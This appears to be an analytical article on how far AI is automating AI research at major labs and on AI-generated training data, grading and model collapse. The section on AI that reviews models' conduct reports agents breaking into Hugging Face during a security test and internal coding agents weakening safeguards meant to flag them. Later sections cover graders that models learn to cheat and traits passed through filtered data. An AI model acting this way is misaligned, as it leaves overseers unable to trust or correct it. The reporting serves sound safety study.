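OpenAI's examples don't fully support the phrase "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI explained that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped to improve later ones, and wrote that these early versions debugged the training. Elsewhere it credited the monitoring to "Codex", which is also the name of a product that had run on earlier models, so an older model may have done some of the monitoring. "Instrumental" also implies that the model would have been worse, or later, without this help, but OpenAI didn't say how many faults Codex found, how many of its fixes engineers accepted, or how much time it saved.

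### OpenAI's statistics on its research agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives measurements and some of the methods behind them. OpenAI announced it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who ran four agents for six hours each would use three, whether or not the agents produced anything useful. The ratio had been below one until June. It covers most but not all use of agents, and OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure engineers in the research organisation as researchers.

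To see what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted the text they produced using Epoch AI's list of AI research activities, which covers deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, while high-level planning remained a very small share. Because this method measures the amount of text, a long report on a healthy run counts for more than a one-line decision to stop a failing one.

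Some of the more persuasive evidence is incidental. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI doesn't believe they moved to another channel staffed by people. Agents have probably taken over much of this work.

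OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed at tasks that researchers hand over to them. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can make a large difference to the success rate. For example, if 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the published rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

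A task could count as successful even if people helped the agent. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. It estimated how often agents succeeded without any intervention, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out:

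| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

The 79% success rate is the most direct figure any developer has given for AI watching over training, but it is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate missed faults from false alarms. A developer needs to know how many of each there were. If nine runs in ten are healthy during a given shift, an agent that always reported "no problem" would be right 90% of the time without catching a single fault. Monitoring tasks may also be easier or shorter than serving tasks, so the gap between 79% and 25% doesn't show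 that agents are especially good at monitoring.

### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October, so the rise in success may not be due to better models alone. For example, suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers assign equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 35%. If they learn what agents are good at and assign four easy tasks for every hard one, the rate rises to 50% with no change in the agents.

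The overall success rate can also fall while the agents improve. If they improve to 70% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, but researchers now give them four hard tasks for every easy one, the overall rate falls to 30%. OpenAI had observed in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would tend to hide improvement. Grouping tasks by length partly solves this problem, but two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Giving each new model the same set of past tasks would remove the effect, provided none of them were in its training data.

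Spending on agents is even less informative about ability. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up 62% from September. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to a shift to more expensive models and changes in how agents behave.

### From faster work to faster progress

Even if agents save researchers a lot of time, progress may not speed up by the same amount. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered the case where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If a researcher used to spend four hours a day on code and four on everything else, even instant coding could at most double their output. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Computing power is another limit. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but the company also had much more computing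 power than in 2025, which could explain part of the increase.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the above-trend result of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. Google's 88% cannot be compared with OpenAI's success rates, because Google counted code changes and OpenAI counted only tasks that researchers had chosen to give to agents.

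Google's position may have changed quickly, or its executives may describe it differently. At the end of November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, had said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

Chinese developers have been more open about their training methods than about who carries them out. The technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi explain how the companies trained specialist models and combined them, in enough detail for others to copy much of the method, but they reveal little about how much of the work AI agents did. For example, DeepSeek used a model to grade open-ended answers during training, but people could still have run every part of the process.

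### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic's disclosures come mainly from its risk reports, which have to address whether AI is accelerating its research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the February 2026 report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

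The last objection rests partly on an early 2025 experiment in which METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced programmers to use AI on their own open-source projects. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Models have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown finding is out of date, but people can still misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

In its next public report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

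The difference between "roughly two" and "less than two" matters because of Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

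Developers don't always have a reason to exaggerate. A claim that AI builds AI may help sell a product, but it can also trigger a company's own safety commitments or invite regulation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that when OpenAI published its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

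### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

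METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
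| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. As with Epoch's own index, gaining twice as many points a year does not necessarily mean gaining twice as much useful ability.

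The scores of unreleased models make it difficult to argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could make that argument.

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and well before agents could do much research. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused exactly 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

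Readers can't check that 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what Anthropic had removed. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

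Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If each had contributed half of past progress, and growth in computing power stayed the same, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods also takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

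rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, increasing the rate two- to threefold therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

The agreement between ten and 12 is interesting but not very strong evidence. The calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't confirm that it did, and the result depends heavily on the relative importance of labour and experiments. The staff's figure is also self-reported, with the same weaknesses that METR identified in Anthropic's earlier survey.

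### AI that reviews models' conduct

Developers also use AI to look for cheating, deception and other misconduct during training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and expanded its monitoring. In October, it said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's monitoring did not yet cover reinforcement learning runs when researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, began a three-week test of it, and they found other gaps, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said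 two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. An agent that maintains training systems may therefore be able to affect the checks on its own conduct.

### Records that would settle how much is automated

OpenAI's February announcement is the weakest evidence on this question, because the company chose a few successes and gave no totals. Its later statistics are better because OpenAI defined them, can repeat them, and included unflattering results such as the 25% success rate on serving code. But OpenAI chose the measures, and nobody outside the company can recalculate the results. METR's assessment is the strongest evidence, because its staff saw internal data and reached their own conclusions. However, it mainly covers the speed of Anthropic's progress, with much less on who watches training runs at night.

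A developer could answer that question more directly by logging, for every fault in a major run, whether an agent or a person noticed it first, who found the cause, who made the repair, and whether anyone had to approve the repair. The log should include faults that agents missed and people discovered later, and repairs that engineers had to reverse. The developer could let an assessor such as METR check the full log and publish only the totals, which would reveal little about its training methods.

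Measuring how much time agents save would require a comparison with work done without them. In a survey described in OpenAI's November report, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the best coding agents. These figures are guesses about a hypothetical choice. OpenAI could instead pick some smaller training runs at random, have people watch them without agents for a few weeks, and compare the computing power lost to faults and the staff hours spent on repairs with those for runs watched with agents.

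## What happens when AI produces the training material

The claim about AI in training also covers the material models learn from. Developers that publish their models' weights have documented their use of AI to produce this material much better than their use of AI for monitoring. Their technical reports describe using AI to write or rewrite text for pretraining, work out answers to problems, build tasks with automatic checks, and grade answers.

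### Writing and rewriting text

A developer usually starts with a web page and asks a model to turn it into another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. The page supplies the facts, so the model has less to make up. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a large Qwen model that wrote several question-and-answer pairs for each page and could decline to write any if the page was too poor. The team also tried rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia, but the model sometimes invented references and web addresses.

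The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi has described one of the largest efforts by an open developer to generate training data with AI. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the institute's report on a family of six models, AI generated about 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Four of the models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Microsoft AI, by contrast, tried to keep AI-generated text out of pretraining altogether.

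Variety is the main difficulty at this scale, because a model asked repeatedly for a programming problem tends to produce near-copies. The K2 team therefore seeded each request with one of 1,304 algorithms, a random piece of real code, and random settings for difficulty, subject and style. This produced 259 million tasks. Even tasks about the same algorithm shared only about 1% of their five-token sequences, on average. The generator still ended 73% of the tasks with "Good luck!", a phrase the team removed.

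Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so people reviewed random samples, which the team considered one of its most valuable practices. For example, the team found that most of the maths problems with the longest solutions involved factoring a large number or checking whether it was prime. It had expected these to be the hardest problems.

### Worked answers and the effect of filtering

A developer produces worked answers by collecting problems and having a model write out its reasoning and solution for each, and may discard solutions that fail a check. DeepSeek's specialist models produced worked answers for the models that later learned from them. The K2 team had models from two other developers solve about 250 million maths problems, then had one of those models rewrite many of the solutions as study guides and dialogues. The solutions and rewrites together came to more than 3 trillion tokens.

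The K2 team deliberately left most of these answers unchecked. *K2-Horizon* argues that a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps and notation, so discarding it would waste good material and reduce variety. This argument is reasonable for an isolated slip such as 2 + 2 = 5, but less convincing when pages of reasoning depend on an early mistake. The team did remove answers that were cut off or stuck in a loop, and used programs to check answers to instructions with exact requirements, such as a word limit.

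When a developer does filter, the result depends on the difficulty of the problems as well as the quality of the grader. Suppose a share w of the answers is wrong, and the grader misjudges right and wrong answers at the same rate, e. The share of wrong answers among those it keeps is:

wrong share after filtering = w × e / [w × e + (1 − w) × (1 − e)]

| Grader's error rate | Wrong after filtering, if 40% were wrong before | Wrong after filtering, if 90% were wrong before |
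|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| 25% | 18.2% | 75.0% |

If 900 of 1,000 answers to hard problems are wrong, a grader with a 5% error rate keeps 95 right answers and 45 wrong ones. A grader that seems accurate on easy problems can therefore produce poor data on hard ones, which are often the problems a developer most wants.

A second grader helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In this example, requiring both to accept an answer cuts the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 32.1% to 2.4%. If the second grader makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share doesn't change. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on similar data, may be closer to this case.

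### Tasks and environments with automatic checks

An agent needs somewhere to act and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how an AI agent built both for general tasks such as planning a trip:

1. The agent collects data, such as hotels and prices, and stores them in a database.
2. It writes software tools for looking up the data.
3. It proposes a simple task, along with one program that solves the task and another that checks solutions. The solving program has to use the tools and can't read the database directly.
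4. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises either program. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process.

One trip-planning task forbade repeating a city, hotel or restaurant and allowed less money for restaurants if the hotel was expensive. Finding such a plan requires searching many combinations, but a program can check a proposed plan quickly. DeepSeek then had its model attempt the tasks and kept those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

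DeepSeek also used 50,275 search tasks with AI-written questions. It kept a question only if an agent with search tools confirmed that the reference answer was correct and that every answer from a group of other agents was wrong. The problems in 24,667 programming tasks came from real projects on GitHub, but an agent installed the software and got the tests to run. In all, AI wrote the prompts for about 64% of the 85,267 agent tasks that DeepSeek lists.

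By September 2026, DeepSeek had divided this work among several agents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the process for programming tasks. One agent chooses a starting point in a project and designs the tests, and another sets up the environment and removes anything that would reveal the solution. Several more attempt the task. An inspection agent looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes them before the task goes through the checks again. People supply the raw material, including records of employees' work with the model and reports of its failures, but an AI agent carries out the final inspection described in the paper.

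Because DeepSeek left the training methods unchanged in this version, it credits essentially all of the post-training gains to improvements in the generated tasks and environments. This is good evidence that the quality of generated tasks matters, but it doesn't show how they compare with tasks written by people.

The rule for keeping tasks also affects their difficulty. Yu and colleagues kept a task only if a reference solution passed when replayed and at least two of five independent attempts succeeded. They also tested whether the checks rejected incomplete work. In an audit of 100 random tasks, every reference solution ran and passed. The two-of-five requirement would almost never keep a task that the agent solves 1% of the time, while DeepSeek's rule would keep it about 63% of the time. DeepSeek's rule therefore lets in harder tasks, but also more tasks whose only "success" was a checker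 error.

When a task has no exact answer, the agent has to write a marking scheme instead. In *Autodata* (2026), an agent uses a single document to write a legal question and a list of weighted criteria for marking answers. A weak model then tries the question five times and a strong model three times. The agent revises the question for up to 15 rounds, aiming for one that needs real legal analysis and that the weak model can't answer.

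### Grading answers

AI grading became well known through Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers according to written principles, and revised them. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the revisions. In the second stage, a model chose which answer in each pair better followed a principle. Anthropic trained a scoring model on these choices and used its scores for RL. People still judged which answers were helpful, while AI judged harm.

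Developers now use AI to grade answers for much more than harm. For V3.2, for example, DeepSeek used separate grading criteria for each prompt. People then mainly review the principles or criteria rather than individual answers, and occasionally test whether the AI's grades match human ones.

### Disclosure by closed developers

Companies that keep their weights private reveal much less about generated data. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists data generated inside the company as one of several sources. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentions data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Neither card gives the amount of AI-written text, the number of generated tasks or the share that people checked.

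The companies sometimes publish a method without saying how much they use it. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI described how it taught its reasoning models a safety policy. One model wrote the training answers, and another, which had access to the policy, graded them. Outsiders can conclude that these companies use AI-generated data and AI graders, but can't tell whether the companies rely on them as heavily as DeepSeek does.

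### Generated and human data compared

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared equal amounts of generated and ordinary web text by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights. Training only on web text that a model had rewritten was no better than training on the original. But at larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on textbooks that a model had written from outlines did notably worse than those trained on web text.

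The speed-up may be smaller for frontier developers, because Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text as their baseline and these developers select theirs carefully. The benefit of generated text also seemed to shrink as models grew. Kang and colleagues found that a larger generator didn't necessarily produce better data than one with about 8 billion weights. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that no single ingredient is enough to produce good generated data, and recommends rewriting good sources over adding new low-quality material.

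In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google ran an early test of training on comparisons graded by AI. They trained one summarising model on human preferences and another on AI preferences, and people liked the two models' summaries about equally.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues compared human-labelled and AI-generated training data at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). They estimated that a human-labelled comparison costs $1.30, while a generated one costs about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. At every budget up to $1,000, generated data matched or beat human data on helpfulness, but most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. One model got worse at the highest budget.

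The results also allow a rough comparison at equal size, because about 9,800 generated helpfulness examples cost $100 and 10,000 human ones cost $13,000. On helpfulness, two of the three models did better with 10,000 human examples than with any amount of generated data tested. On summaries, human data never matched generated data. The Llama model's summaries beat the reference summaries 59% of the time after training on 10,000 human examples, and at most 72% of the time after training on generated ones.

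These scores come from an AI judge, which might favour AI-made data. To check, two of the researchers each labelled 50 comparisons per task. The judge agreed with them 66% to 78% of the time, while they agreed with each other on 80% of the comparisons for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. The judge therefore agreed with the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, though 50 comparisons per task is a small sample.

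Research on agents has produced strong results but fewer controlled tests. *QUEST* (2026) reports that a research agent trained entirely on generated tasks scored best overall among recent open agents on eight benchmarks, and approached or beat some closed agents. This shows that generated tasks can be enough for post-training, although the underlying model had still learned from human text.

### Models that set their own problems

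In *Absolute Zero*, a system from 2025, one model invents small programming problems and also solves them. It might have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code, so the answers don't depend on the model's opinion. The model earns this reward for each problem it sets:

reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds

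The model receives a reward of 0.75 for setting a problem that is solved in a quarter of attempts and nothing for an impossible one, which encourages it to set problems that it can only just solve.

After this training, a Qwen2.5 programming model with 7 billion weights gained an average of 10.2 points across maths and programming tests, and 15.2 points in maths alone. The average gain was 5.7 points for the 3-billion-weight version and 13.2 for the 14-billion-weight version, but only 3.2 for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The maths result looks like transfer from programming, but the much smaller Llama gain suggests that the starting model accounts for part of it. Qwen2.5 models also improve at maths when trained with random rewards.

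Problems that a model sets itself are harder to use when a program can't check the answers. R-Zero, another system from 2025, treated the model's most common answer to each maths question as the correct one. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. The filtering example had the same problem, which limits how long such a system can keep improving without outside information.

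Production systems now use part of this idea. DeepSeek rewards its model for constructing difficult, correct tasks, but starts from real workflows and code, so new information keeps entering the training material.

### Repeated training on generated text

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that language models can get worse when each is trained on the previous one's output and no new information comes in, an effect they called model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. The text got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

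Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and each model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous model. The chance that none of those documents mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Once the fact is gone, later models cannot recover it.

Developers don't usually discard all their human text, and this makes a large difference. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data each time with adding generated data to everything collected so far. For a simple linear model, the error due to noise after n rounds is:

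- with replacement: n × the original error
- with accumulation: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × the original error

"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" compares two ways of repeatedly training models on data generated by earlier models. In its analysis of linear regression, if each round's data replaces the earlier data, the error after ten rounds is ten times as large as after the first. If the new data is added to the earlier data, the error after ten rounds is at most 1.55 times as large, and it never exceeds about 1.64 times however long the process continues. The paper's experiments with language models showed the same pattern. Filtering the generated data can also help, because a program that checks answers adds information that the generating model didn't have.

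Kang and colleagues found mixed evidence after a single round of training on model-generated text. Rewritten web text caused no decline at the scales they considered foreseeable, but mixtures with model-written textbooks showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. Rewriting probably does less harm because the source pages contain content from outside the generator. The risk of collapse is a reason to keep human data and measure variety, but these results don't suggest that any use of generated data will ruin a model.

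### Graders that reward the wrong thing

The filtering example assumed a fixed error rate, but RL can make a grader's errors more common. If the grader wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, training makes the model give that kind of answer more often. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect, using a large scoring model in place of human judgement. As they trained a model to score well with a smaller grader, the smaller grader's scores kept rising, while the scores from the large model rose and then fell.

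Developers try to find such weaknesses before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes office tasks in which an AI agent writes the instructions, supporting documents, model answers and marking criteria. The team then uses its knowledge of how the graders work to try to cheat them, and fixes the vague or exploitable criteria that successful cheats reveal. The grader runs in a separate environment that the agent being graded can't alter, and it opens the files and checks the calculations.

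DeepSeek also inspects tasks again whenever it uses them in a new training run, because a stronger model may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed. Both methods should reduce cheating, but neither can show that all shortcuts are gone. AI agents that inspect a task may also miss the same shortcuts as the agents that built it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found a problem that ordinary filtering doesn't catch, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard outputs containing anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats far more often than before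 when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that harmful tendencies could also pass to a student this way.

Hidden transmission of traits is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that a trait shifts the teacher's internal activity in a direction partly specific to that model, so its outputs carry a weaker signal for a different model. This matters for merging because developers often distil specialist models into a student with the same starting weights. The K2 models learned from other developers' models, which should make hidden transmission less likely.

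Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect reliably passes on traits. In their experiments it appeared with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with none. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also cites work that found the effect brittle. However, Cloud and colleagues produced it in OpenAI's models through a fine-tuning service whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose, so it isn't clear how far the LoRA finding applies.

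Traits may also pass through grades alone. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small student models write made-up words or numbers, then trained them on scores from a judge model with a favourite animal. The students never saw any text from the judge. Their preferences made small but statistically significant moves towards the judge's in 17 of 48 experiments. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animals by about 7%, often with no measurable change in the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. In further tests, however, judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers changed some students' answers.

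A possible remedy is to limit how far the student drifts early in training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities, then gradually removed it:

loss = error on the teacher's examples + λ × drift from the base model

Here λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to 0. When student models learned maths from a teacher model with a favourite animal, the average rise in the probability of naming that animal fell from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. The average gain in maths fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points, although one Llama model lost 7.3 points of its gain. Rewording the data worked less consistently. The method reduces unwanted traits even if the developer doesn't know what they are, but the researchers tested it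 only on models with up to 8 billion weights and mostly on animal preferences.

### Detecting generated data from outside

When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can look for repeated phrases or run software that tries to recognise AI-written text. If they have only the finished model, they have to look for traces in its answers, such as overusing another model's typical phrases or identifying itself as that model. Neither is strong evidence, because a model can pick up both habits from the AI-written text and chatbot transcripts now common on the web. A developer can also remove obvious signs, as the K2 team did with the phrase "Good luck!".

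Watermarks give a better test. The developer of a teacher model can use a secret key to make it slightly favour certain tokens, then check whether another model has picked up the same preference. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that this could detect training on watermarked text even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked. But the test works only if the teacher's developer added a watermark, and usually only someone with the key can run it. Hidden traits could in principle serve as a similar marker, but they pass too unreliably between different models.

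None of these tests can measure how much of a model's training material AI produced. They are also nearly useless when AI generates the tasks or grades the answers, because the student model then learns from its own attempts and may never imitate another model's text.
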